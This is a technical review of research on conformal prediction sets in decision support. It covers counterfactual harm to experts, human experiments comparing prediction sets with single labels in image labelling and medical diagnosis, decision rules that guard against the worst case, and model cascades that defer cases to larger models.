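A strict display guarantees a wrong answer whenever the set omits the true label. It can therefore make a doctor misdiagnose a patient they would have diagnosed correctly alone, which *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls counterfactual harm. The paper shows how to limit this harm before anyone uses the system.

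Under the strong form of monotonicity, a doctor who was right when choosing from every label would also be right with any smaller set that contains the true one. Harm then occurs only when the doctor was right alone and the set omits the true label. A hospital can count such cases in its old records. To keep the expected rate of harm within a chosen limit, it needs a coverage level at which

(harmed cases + 1) / (all cases + 1) ≤ limit

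With 999 old cases and a limit of 1%, at most nine of them may be harmed.

If only the weak form holds, the records give a range instead. Suppose a doctor was right alone on 760 of 1,000 cases, and the sets omit the true label in 20 of those. Of the 240 cases the doctor got wrong, the sets contain the true label in 200. The harm is at least 2%, as before, but could be as high as 22%, because the sets might help with some of those 200 cases while causing errors in an equal number of others. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the two bounds is often large.

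In their experiments, every strict display caused some harm unless it showed all the labels. The coverage level with the highest accuracy also broke a 1% limit on harm, so a hospital with that limit would have to accept lower accuracy. Whether the hospital should accept it depends on how it regards errors that it causes itself. If a strict display corrects 13 diagnoses in every 100 and spoils 3, patients are better off overall, but the three whose diagnoses were spoiled could fairly complain that their doctor would have been right without it.

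One compromise, suggested in the 2022 paper, is to let experts switch off a strict display in extreme circumstances. The paper compares strict displays to flight systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. Nobody knows how much of the strict display's advantage would remain if experts overrode it often.

A limit on average harm can also hide harm to a small group. If every prediction set omitted a disease that affects 1% of patients, average coverage would fall by only one percentage point. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies this problem in plant identification, where a few common species account for most photographs and many threatened species appear in few.

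One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each label, but for 90% coverage, any label with fewer than nine calibration cases then has to appear in every set. A system with thousands of rare species would produce very long lists. Ding and colleagues suggest dividing each label's probability by how common the label is. A species with a 2% probability that makes up 0.1% of photographs scores 20, while one with a 60% probability that makes up 30% scores 2, so the rare species enters the set first. Their other method averages the shared threshold and the separate ones. With a 90% target, it guarantees only 80% coverage overall, although in practice coverage stayed close to the target.

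### Why the best set may leave out the likeliest label

Conformal methods usually add labels to a prediction set in order of probability. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be the wrong order for a human expert. In its example, labels X, Y and Z have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the true label is X, the expert guesses at random. When it is Y or Z, the expert is right 60% of the time and otherwise says X, so the expert never confuses Y with Z.

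| Set shown | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| {X} | 0.40 |
| {X, Y} | 0.41 |
| {X, Y, Z} | 0.49 |
| {Y, Z} | 0.60 |

The best set, {Y, Z}, omits the most probable label, X, because X causes all the expert's confusion. A conformal method that ranks labels by probability can never produce this set.

The example also shows that choosing a set for accuracy alone can cause harm. With {Y, Z}, the expert is wrong about every case of X. Without the set, the expert would have been right about a third of them, so the set harms 13% of all cases.

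De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set, or even guaranteeing a useful approximation to it, is NP-hard. They therefore propose a greedy algorithm that considers the most probable label, then the top two, then the top three and so on. From each group, it builds a set one label at a time, adding whichever label most improves the expert's predicted accuracy or reduces it least. It keeps the best set it finds. The expert's predicted accuracy with this set is always at least as high as with any conformal set based on the same ranking.

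They tested it on the same noisy photographs, simulating answers from records of people working unaided. The large experiment on strict and lenient displays used noise level 110.

| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
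| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Most of the gain comes from using a prediction set at all. The greedy algorithm adds at most 1.4 points, even when given the exact model that generated the answers. When Straitouri and colleagues compared that model's predictions with real people's answers, accuracy followed the same trend but at different levels. A hospital should probably start with conformal sets and consider a more elaborate method only if its doctors keep confusing the same few diagnoses.

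### Letting the expert propose the set

Another way to reduce harm is to have the expert propose a set of plausible labels, which the model then prunes or extends. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* and prove that the smallest sets with the required guarantees use two probability thresholds, one for labels the expert proposed and one for all the others.

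Suppose a doctor proposes {A, C} for the split case, and the model uses its average probabilities of 0.443 for A, 0.457 for B and 0.10 for C. If the model keeps proposed labels with a probability of at least 0.15 and adds new ones with a probability of at least 0.40, it keeps A, drops C and adds B.

The designer sets the thresholds by choosing how often the model may remove a true label the expert included and how often it must add one the expert missed. For example, if the doctor's lists contain the true label 80% of the time, and the model removes it in 5% of those cases and adds it in 60% of the others, the final coverage is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 88%.

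Each threshold comes from its own group of past cases, so if the doctor misses few diagnoses, the threshold for adding labels may rest on very little data. Doctors may also change what they propose once they learn what the model tends to add. Noorani and colleagues therefore offer a version that adjusts one of the thresholds after each case, depending on whether the doctor's list contained the true label.

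The method was tested on images, numerical predictions and written medical cases. With suitable settings, the joint sets had higher coverage, smaller size, or both, compared with the human's or the model's own sets. Somebody still has to choose a label from the joint set, and the method's guarantees don't extend to that choice.

### What a person can do with a set

The methods above measure or predict how an expert uses the set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, ask how a person might reason with one. Some participants in an image-labelling study said they chose a label first and then used the set to verify it. Others used the set to narrow down the labels they considered. Clinicians in another study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to rule in conditions serious enough to keep a patient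 in hospital.

These habits can lead to different conclusions from the same set. Suppose a doctor initially gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees the set {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%. The doctor could divide 95% between B and C in proportion to their initial probabilities, giving 63% for B and 32% for C, and leave 5% for A. Or the doctor could split the probability equally between B and C, giving 50% each. Neither method is strictly correct, because the 95% is an average over many cases and may not apply to this one, and the equal split ignores the doctor's initial probabilities.

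Hullman and colleagues mainly object that a prediction set does not show which of its labels are more likely. In the split example, a doctor given the conformal set {A, B, C} would not learn from it that C was less than a quarter as likely as A or B. Accurate probabilities would be more useful to someone who wants the best result on average and has no information that the model lacks.

Showing experts probabilities instead of a set has two problems. Neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, and correcting them fully takes an impractical amount of data when there are many labels. Experts also often have information the model lacks, so even accurate probabilities may be wrong from their point of view. A set at least lets the expert weigh the labels, and it may save effort when there are hundreds of them and no time to consider them all. Experiments that compare sets with single labels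 are a better guide than these arguments to whether people benefit in practice.

### Decisions that guard against the worst case

Prediction sets suit people who care more about avoiding a disaster than about the average result. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues about a decision maker who has only a prediction set. To get the lowest limit on loss that holds at the set's coverage rate, the best policy is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the labels in the set. This doesn't require knowing the labels' relative probabilities.

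This rule ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, ask instead for the lowest expected loss in the worst case. If the true label is outside the set with probability α, the largest possible expected loss of an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive.

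Suppose the set is {A, B}, α is 0.05, and C, a rare but deadly condition, is outside the set. Sending the patient home with a drug has a loss of at most 10 under A or B but 1,000 under C. Keeping the patient in for observation has a loss of at most 20 under A or B and 30 under C. Kiyani and colleagues' rule uses only the losses inside the set, 10 and 20, so the patient goes home. Wang and Dobriban's rule also counts the losses under C, which gives 59.5 for sending the patient home and 20.5 for observation, so the patient stays. That seems clearly right for a condition this dangerous. In Wang and Dobriban's tests, including one on medical diagnosis, their method made fewer critical mistakes than the rule that uses only the losses inside the set.

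Their formula assumes conditional coverage, which standard conformal prediction doesn't guarantee, so the 5% in the example could be far too low for an unusual patient.

Worst-case reasoning is also more useful for choosing a treatment than for choosing a label. If every wrong label has a loss of 1 and the set is {A, B}, then A and B both have a worst-case loss of 1, so worst-case reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them. It is more helpful when some action is tolerable whichever label is true.

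### Labels that experts did not choose

High coverage shows that a set rarely omits the true label, but not whether its other labels are sensible. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using cervical smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. They trained three neural networks to classify small image tiles as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. They then applied three conformal methods to each network and compared the sets with labels from four experts on 438 test tiles.

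The sets usually contained at least one label an expert had chosen. But they often included labels no expert had chosen, and they did not reflect where the experts disagreed. Hagos and colleagues conclude that checking coverage alone overstates how good the sets are. The sets worked better for identifying ambiguous tiles than for detecting images unlike the training data.

An extra label may be correct, since four experts can all overlook the same possibility. The study also excluded some of the most ambiguous tiles by keeping only those on which at least two experts agreed. Still, a screening system that lists a high-grade lesion when no expert sees one could cause needless worry and follow-up tests. Because conformal prediction limits omitted labels but not extra ones, a hospital should compare a sample of its prediction sets with several experts' labels before showing the sets to staff.

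### Showing undominated labels

Sets of undominated labels have no coverage guarantee, and this matters most with a strict display. The doctor would have to answer A in the unanimous example and could never answer C in the split one. A lenient display is safer unless the sets are calibrated, and it should make clear that labels missing from the list may still be quite likely.

Calibration looks feasible because the 2022 search for the best coverage level and the 2024 limit on harm both work with other families of sets, and a credal classifier can supply a family that grows as the designer adjusts one setting. With the method of Löhr and colleagues, lowering the likelihood threshold adds networks. Adding networks can stop one label from dominating another but can't create dominance, so the list of undominated labels never shrinks. A hospital could measure at each threshold how often the list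 contains the true label, and how often it omits a label that the doctor had correctly chosen alone. Even the lowest threshold might leave the list at {A} in the unanimous example, so the hospital would also need a setting that shows every label.

Hullman and colleagues' objection is weaker for undominated labels, because the model has no settled ranking of A and B for the list {A, B} to hide. The list does leave out how much the ensemble members' probabilities differ, so a display could add the ranges, 38–50% for A and 40–52% for B. It could also report that every member gives C a probability of 10%, which a doctor would need to know if C were the deadly condition.

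## What experiments show about prediction sets and single labels

Most software that advises people shows them a single label. A prediction set can include the right answer when the model's first choice is wrong, but the person then has to pick it out from the other labels. The experiment on strict and lenient displays compared two ways of using a set, so it can't show whether people would have done better with one label. A few other studies come closer to answering this, but their results conflict.

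### Higher trust with the same accuracy

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 30 online participants to label 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Half saw the model's most probable label beside each photograph, and half saw a conformal set with a target coverage of 90%. Both groups also rated the model from 1 to 10.

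| | Single label | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the hardest third | 64% | 66% |
| Usefulness rating | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Trust rating | 5.9 | 8.0 |

People who saw sets trusted the model more and found it more useful, but they were no more accurate. With only 15 people in each group, the true difference in accuracy could be as large as seven percentage points in either direction.

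The choice of photographs favoured the sets. Babbar and colleagues hand-picked the 18 photographs so that the single label was wrong on six, and the set contained the true label on all six. In normal use, a conformal set with 90% coverage would sometimes omit the true label. Even with this advantage, the sets did not improve accuracy, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that people benefit from them.

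In a second study, 60 people saw either ordinary conformal sets or sets from a system that had learned to defer some images. Leaving those images out of the calibration lets the system use shorter sets with the same coverage. On 12 of the 15 photographs, both kinds of set contained the true label. People were right 88% of the time with the shorter sets and 81% with the longer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other three photographs, the ordinary set omitted the true label, while the deferring system showed no labels. Judging from the paper's averages, people were right on these three about 28% of the time with no labels and 11% with the ordinary set.

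This paper found a gain in accuracy only over longer prediction sets, not over single labels. Noorani and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that sets can make people more accurate.

### Conformal sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a much larger trial and registered their plan in advance. Each of 450 people did one of three tasks:

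- name an object in a photograph with an awkward viewpoint, which stayed on the screen for 0.22 seconds
- choose the emotion that a Reddit comment expresses
- say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician

For each task in Cresswell and colleagues' study, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists, and participants could always choose a label outside the list or set.

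| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average size of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal sets compared with lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The effect sizes in the last two rows are the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical spread in accuracy among people in a group. Average accuracy was higher with conformal sets than with lists of three on every task. On the emotions task, for example, it was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three.

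Cresswell and colleagues replaced one data set in their registered plan because it contained too many sentences in other languages, and they used a simpler statistical test than planned. Neither change seems likely to explain a result that appeared in all three tasks.

The sets did not consistently save time. People with conformal sets were fastest on the objects and the names, but only the difference on the names was statistically significant. People without help were fastest on the emotions. The time it takes to read a list can cancel out the benefit of having fewer labels to consider.

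No participant in the trial saw a single label, so the trial does not show that sets are better than single labels. The missing comparison matters because the model alone was more accurate than any group of participants on the emotions and the names. Participants would have done better on those tasks by always accepting the model's first choice, but neither display showed which label that was. On the objects, even people without help were more accurate than the model.

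The gains were also largest when the conformal set contained only one label. A single-label display would have shown the same label in those cases, but it wouldn't have signaled that the model was confident. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. For a given set length, people did about equally well in both versions, but the second version had fewer sets with one label. Much of the advantage over lists of three may therefore have come from showing one label when the model was confident.

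Switching to a weaker model that labelled 61.1% of the objects correctly reduced people's accuracy much more with conformal sets than with lists of three, because the weaker model produced fewer one-label sets. Even with the stronger model, conformal sets tended to make people less accurate on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

### A direct comparison with single labels

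Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested single labels as well as prediction sets in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people, excluded one, and assigned the rest to four groups of about 150. One group worked without help. The others saw either the model's most probable label, its ten most probable labels, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. Each person labelled 16 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and earned $0.25 for each correct answer. Participants could search the full list of classes if they disagreed with the model.

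Four of the 16 images were ordinary photographs like those the model had learned from. The other 12 had heavy blur or artificial snow or frost. Zhang and colleagues also divided the images into easy and hard ones, and then into those with shorter and longer conformal sets.

| Images | Average labels in conformal set | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy | 5 (shorter), 28 (longer) | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
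| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Single labels did best on the easy distorted images and conformal sets on the hard ones. On the hard ordinary images with shorter sets, the 95% interval for accuracy with conformal sets (66.5% to 81.3%) overlaps the interval for ten labels but lies just above that for a single label (47.2% to 63.7%). On the hard ordinary images with longer conformal sets, averaging about 51 labels, accuracy with those sets fell to 52.8%. The paper's text gives 2.6 and 19.5 as the average set sizes for the hard ordinary images, but its table lists those figures for the easy images.

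The definition of "hard" partly determined these results. An image was hard if the model gave its true label a probability below about 49%. The model's first choice was right on all 40 easy images and on only 10 of the 40 hard ones. A single label was therefore almost certain to help on the easy images and to mislead on most of the hard ones. A hospital couldn't use this definition to decide which display to show, because it wouldn't know the true label.

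Averaging over easy and hard images gives much smaller differences.

| | No help | Model alone | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 53% | 73% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Distorted images | 38% | 52% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

On the ordinary images, people with any of the displays did about as well as the model alone. The selection included more hard images than usual, since the model generally labels about 82.5% of ordinary images correctly. With a typical mix, the model's first choice would be right more often, so there would be fewer images where prediction sets could help.

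On the distorted images, people with any of the displays beat the model, and those with conformal sets did best. This is the study's best evidence for showing sets, and it applies to conditions absent from the model's training. The conformal guarantee does not cover such images, but the sets for the hard distorted images still contained the true label 90% of the time, because they contained many more labels. Coverage was lower for distorted images in general, at 72% to 91% depending on the type of distortion, so sets might help less in ordinary use.

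Participants didn't seem to value conformal sets more than the other displays. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.78 for conformal sets, $1.70 for a single label and $1.84 for ten labels. This casts some doubt on whether a larger study would find the higher trust that Babbar and colleagues reported.

### Lists of diagnoses for doctors

The participants in these three studies were members of the public. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 101 American radiologists assessed 20 cases each, or 2,020 in total. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

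One group worked without help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first suggestion was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
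| Doctors' gain in accuracy over no help | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Doctors followed a right first suggestion | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Doctors followed a wrong first suggestion | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Only step-by-step reasoning was clearly better than no help. Doctors who saw the list followed wrong first suggestions at least twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

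This is a reason for caution about lists, but it is not a test of conformal sets. The list always had five entries, however confident the model was, and had no coverage guarantee. It contained the correct diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, always in first or second place. The last three entries were always wrong, so a list of the first two would have had the same coverage without those distractions.

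Unlike a conformal set, the list also came with explanations that favored its first entry. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues publish, the explanations describe the first diagnosis as the best fit and give reasons why each of the others is less likely.

The model produced new answers for each format, so the groups did not all face the same mistakes. Its first suggestion was wrong in seven cases with the list and in five with the single diagnosis, and the extra mistakes may have been unusually convincing. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, doctors' accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and reasoning had no significant advantage. In a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the model was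 right, doctors still did better with reasoning than with the list. The high rate of following wrong suggestions is a reason for concern, but the study doesn't establish that listing several diagnoses caused it.

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) compared single labels with prediction sets in a study of 62 cardiologists reading electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Sets significantly improved diagnostic accuracy, with an effect size of 0.53 on complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Case-specific explanations improved accuracy further.

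This was a "Wizard of Oz" study, meaning that researchers simulated the system's advice. The size of the benefit may therefore depend on how closely that advice resembled a real model's, including how often the sets left out the right diagnosis.

### When a longer list is worth reading

These studies disagree partly because of the length of the sets. Ding and colleagues simulate two extreme kinds of user. One recognises the true label whenever the set contains it, so extra labels do no harm. The other picks a label from the set at random, so each extra wrong label reduces the chance of a correct answer.

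Zhang and colleagues' participants performed between these two kinds of user. The longer sets for hard ordinary images contained the true label 90% of the time, so the first kind of user would have been right 90% of the time. The second kind would have been right about 2% of the time if every set had 51 labels. The participants were right 52.8% of the time. Of all their wrong answers on ordinary images with conformal sets, 60% came when the set contained the true label.

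Zhang and colleagues conclude that set length did not matter on the hard distorted images, since accuracy was 45.1% with the shorter sets and 51.1% with the longer ones. But the images with longer sets were also much easier to recognise. Without help, participants identified 52.2% of them correctly, compared with 23.6% of the images with shorter sets. So the shorter sets raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and the longer ones did not raise it. A list of 30 labels can be very useful to someone who has no idea what an image shows, but a list of 91 seems too long even then.

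The share of hard cases also affects which display is better. On the distorted images, conformal sets reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with a single label when the image was easy. When the image was hard, they raised it by about 19 points, averaged across shorter and longer sets. At those rates, sets would give higher overall accuracy if more than about a third of the images were hard.

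The true break-even point is probably lower. Easy distorted images usually have conformal sets of one or two labels, but Zhang and colleagues wanted to study a range of lengths, so the sets for such images in their experiment averaged 5 and 28 labels. In ordinary use, sets should do less damage on easy cases because many would be single labels. More than half of the sets for ordinary ImageNet photographs contained at most one label.

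This helps explain why conformal sets did well in Cresswell and colleagues' trial. The sets averaged fewer than three labels and often contained only one, so people rarely had to search a long list. The radiologists always saw five diagnoses, even when the model's output justified showing only one.

A system could also hold back sets that are unlikely to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this for hard distorted images with long sets, where people did just as well without help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies how a system could learn when to show a set, using answers from the experiment on strict and lenient displays. The system would have to predict how well each person would do alone, because a long set that is useless to one person can help another.

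### What the display says about confidence

The displays in these studies differed in more than the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues showed a confidence score beside each label to the groups that saw one or ten labels, but not to the group that saw conformal sets. This may explain some of the sets' poor results on easy images. Someone with ten labels could ignore the rest if the first had a score of, say, 95%, while someone with a conformal set knew the order of the labels but could not tell whether the first was far ahead of the second.

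The scores may have done harm on the hard distorted images, where they were unreliable. In the half of these images with shorter sets, the model's first choice was always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people without help. Some participants said they trusted predictions with high scores. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra labels from that of the missing scores, and Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing conformal sets with lists whose scores have been corrected.

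Cresswell and colleagues told participants how likely the correct answer was to be in the set, but did not show them scores or the model's ranking. On the emotions task, participants saw a 92% probability for every comment, although 92% was the average coverage over all comments. The 2024 blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* criticises medical writers who describe the average guarantee as if it held for each patient.

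Participants seem to have trusted the stated coverage. They chose a label from the conformal set 95% of the time on the objects, 92% on the emotions and 99% on the names, close to the stated 94%, 92% and 98%. Relying on the average coverage is reasonable over a whole test, but Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage may be lower for cases with large sets. A display could avoid this problem by showing the coverage measured for sets of the same size.

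### Expertise and timing

A prediction set is most useful to people who can recognise the right answer but might not think of it themselves. This fits Folgado and colleagues' finding that sets helped less experienced cardiologists more. An experienced doctor may already have considered every diagnosis in the set and rejected some of them. In Hagos and colleagues' study of cervical smears, the conformal set exactly matched the experts' own set of labels for only about a third of the image tiles.

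Expertise also changes how people respond to wrong advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study of skin disease in which explanations made members of the public more accurate, largely because they deferred to the model. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Results from the public may therefore not apply to doctors, although this study did not test prediction sets.

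The skin study's result also differs from that of the radiology study, where doctors did best with step-by-step reasoning. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the skin study involved a different specialty and different kinds of explanation. They suggest that a display that works in one department may fail in another.

The timing of advice may also matter. In the skin study, people relied more on the model when they saw an explanation before forming their own view, and HospiMedica reports that asking for an initial opinion first may reduce overreliance. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones made little difference. Both could be true, because early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong. Showing it early makes more sense when the model is much more accurate than the doctor.

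### What this means for credal sets

No published experiment seems to have tested how people make decisions with credal sets, but the number of labels would often be manageable. In Corani and Zaffalon's tests, the credal classifier's indeterminate predictions contained an average of 2.6 labels, about as many as the conformal sets in the emotions task.

Single-label predictions could be a greater problem. Cresswell and colleagues' participants gained most from one-label conformal sets, which usually mean the model is confident. But a credal classifier also returns one label in cases like the unanimous example, where A is wrong 54% of the time. A doctor who has learned to trust one-label conformal sets could easily trust this prediction too much. Showing the probability of A would make the difference clear.

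### A decisive experiment

An experiment that settled whether sets are better than single labels would have to vary the number of labels and the information about confidence separately. At a minimum, it would need five groups:

1. No help
2. The model's most probable label
3. The most probable label with its probability
4. A conformal set
5. A conformal set with a probability for each label

Comparing the second and fourth groups would show what the extra labels contribute when people see no probabilities. Comparing the third and fifth would show whether the extra labels still help once people know how confident the model is. This matters most for a hospital that can already give doctors accurate probabilities. Further groups could see undominated labels, with and without their probability ranges, which would provide the first direct evidence on credal sets.

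Every group should get advice from the same model on the same cases, so that they all face the same mistakes. The cases should be a random sample of those the system would be used on. Researchers can add more hard cases if necessary, but they should then adjust the final averages to account for them. The participants should be professionals with the information they normally have, including information the model lacks. The results should also include the model's accuracy on its own, since a doctor who does worse with the model's advice than the model does alone is not making good use of it.

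Average accuracy could hide harm to individual patients. Researchers should therefore report people's accuracy separately for cases where the model's first choice was right, cases where the true label was elsewhere in the prediction set, and cases where the set did not include it. They should also compare each group with the results of people who had no help, to find the cases where advice made a correct diagnosis less likely.

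Such an experiment would have to be large. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotions task, the typical spread in accuracy among people with the same display was about nine percentage points, so an experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. Five groups would need about 700 people, roughly seven times the number of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study. Fewer people would be needed if each doctor used every display, on different cases, because doctors would then be compared with themselves. The order of the displays would have to vary between doctors, since habits learned with one display could affect how they use the next.

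## Passing the case to a larger model

In a model cascade, a small model processes every case and passes the ones it can't settle to a larger model. The larger model takes the expert's place, but running it usually costs far less than a doctor's time.

Suppose the hospital can send cases like the split one to a larger model that gets 22% of them wrong and costs £20 per case, or 0.01 on a scale where an error costs 1. The expected cost is 0.23, slightly less than the specialist's 0.25 and less than half the cost of committing to A or B.

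An error rate of 22% is possible even though no distribution in the split ensemble's credal set gives any label a probability above 0.52, because the ensemble may be giving the same probabilities to scans that a larger model can tell apart. If half of these scans contain a faint pattern typical of A and the other half one typical of B, small networks that miss both patterns could give probabilities that are right for the group on average but wrong for each scan. If the scans contain no such patterns, the larger model will also be wrong about half the time, and the hospital will have wasted its £20.

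### What a cascade costs to run

The small model runs on every case, so the average computing cost is

small model's cost + deferral rate × larger model's cost

Trying the small model first costs less than always using the larger one only if the share of cases the small model settles exceeds its cost divided by the larger model's. If the small model costs 1 and the larger one 2.7, the small model must settle more than 37% of cases. If the larger one costs 10, the threshold falls to 10%.

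The share of calls to the larger model that a cascade avoids therefore overstates the saving in computation. In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paired language models with 8 and 26 billion parameters and used those sizes to measure computation. Their cascade avoided about 47% of calls to the larger model, but average computation fell by only 16%, from 26.00 to 21.73. In their main image tests, where the small network needed only 5% as much computation as the larger one, the saving was 36% to 57%.

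Adding models to a cascade reduces computation only up to a point. On ImageNet, the cascade that used the least computation had four models. It used 63% less than the largest model alone, with an accuracy of 86.05% compared with the largest model's 86.74%. Adding a fifth, sixth and seventh model increased computation again, because they settled too few extra cases to offset the computation they added.

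### When a confidence threshold works

Most cascades use a confidence threshold, like the one for an expert who is equally accurate on every case. For the hospital's larger model, with its error rate of 0.22 and fee of 0.01, the threshold is 1 − 0.22 − 0.01, or 0.77. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the small model's confidence matches how often it is right and the larger model's error rate doesn't vary with that confidence.

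The second condition often fails because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for both models. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of a group of difficult cases, while the larger model is right on 78% of all cases but only 58% of this group. The rule passes the whole group on, so the hospital gets two more errors per 100 of these cases than if it had kept the small model's predictions.

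A threshold can also fail when the small model is a specialist. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of medical trials and judge whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. It was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions, while a general model with 31 billion parameters was right on 87.5% when given the same text. The table shows their combined accuracy when the specialist passes some questions to the general model.

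| Share passed to the larger model | Least confident answers first | Questions chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% |

Passing on the 10% of questions where the specialist was least confident gained eight correct answers, too few for Li to claim an improvement. Passing on the next 10% lost twenty. When 30% or more were passed on, choosing them by confidence was worse than choosing them at random. Both models usually get the easy questions right, so passing those on changes little, and most of the specialist's advantage is on questions where it is less sure.

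The specialist model's confidence predicted its mistakes well. The model was wrong on 2.6% of the four-fifths of answers it was most confident in and on about 26% of the rest. But the larger model corrected only 37 of the specialist's 89 errors and was wrong on 100 questions the specialist had answered correctly. A deferral rule trained on the two models' records did no better than the specialist's confidence, probably because it had so few useful corrections to learn from. Li suggests that a human reviewer check the uncertain answers instead.

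The larger model had no training for this task and ran with its reasoning mode off, so one trained for the task or run with reasoning on might have been worth consulting. Even so, before building a cascade, a developer should run both models on some labelled cases and count how often the larger one corrects the smaller one's mistakes and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### The conformal cascade

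Language models' confidence is often poorly calibrated, and a confidence threshold does not come with a limit on errors. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, base the decision on the size of a conformal prediction set instead. Their method works on questions with a fixed list of answers:

1. Ask each model every calibration question 16 times. An answer's score is the share of replies that did not give it.
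2. For each model, use the scores of the correct answers to set a conformal threshold for the chosen coverage, such as 90%.
3. Ask the small model the new question 16 times. Its prediction set contains every answer that scores no more than its threshold.
4. If the set has at least one answer and no more than a chosen limit, normally one, return the most frequent answer and stop.
5. Otherwise, repeat the process with the larger model and its own threshold. If that set is also empty or too large, return the larger model's most frequent answer.

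Suppose the small model gives one answer 10 times, a second 4 times and two others once each. Their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a threshold of 0.50, only the first answer is in the set, so the question stays with the small model. With a threshold of 0.80, the set has two answers, so the question goes to the larger model unless the limit is two or more.

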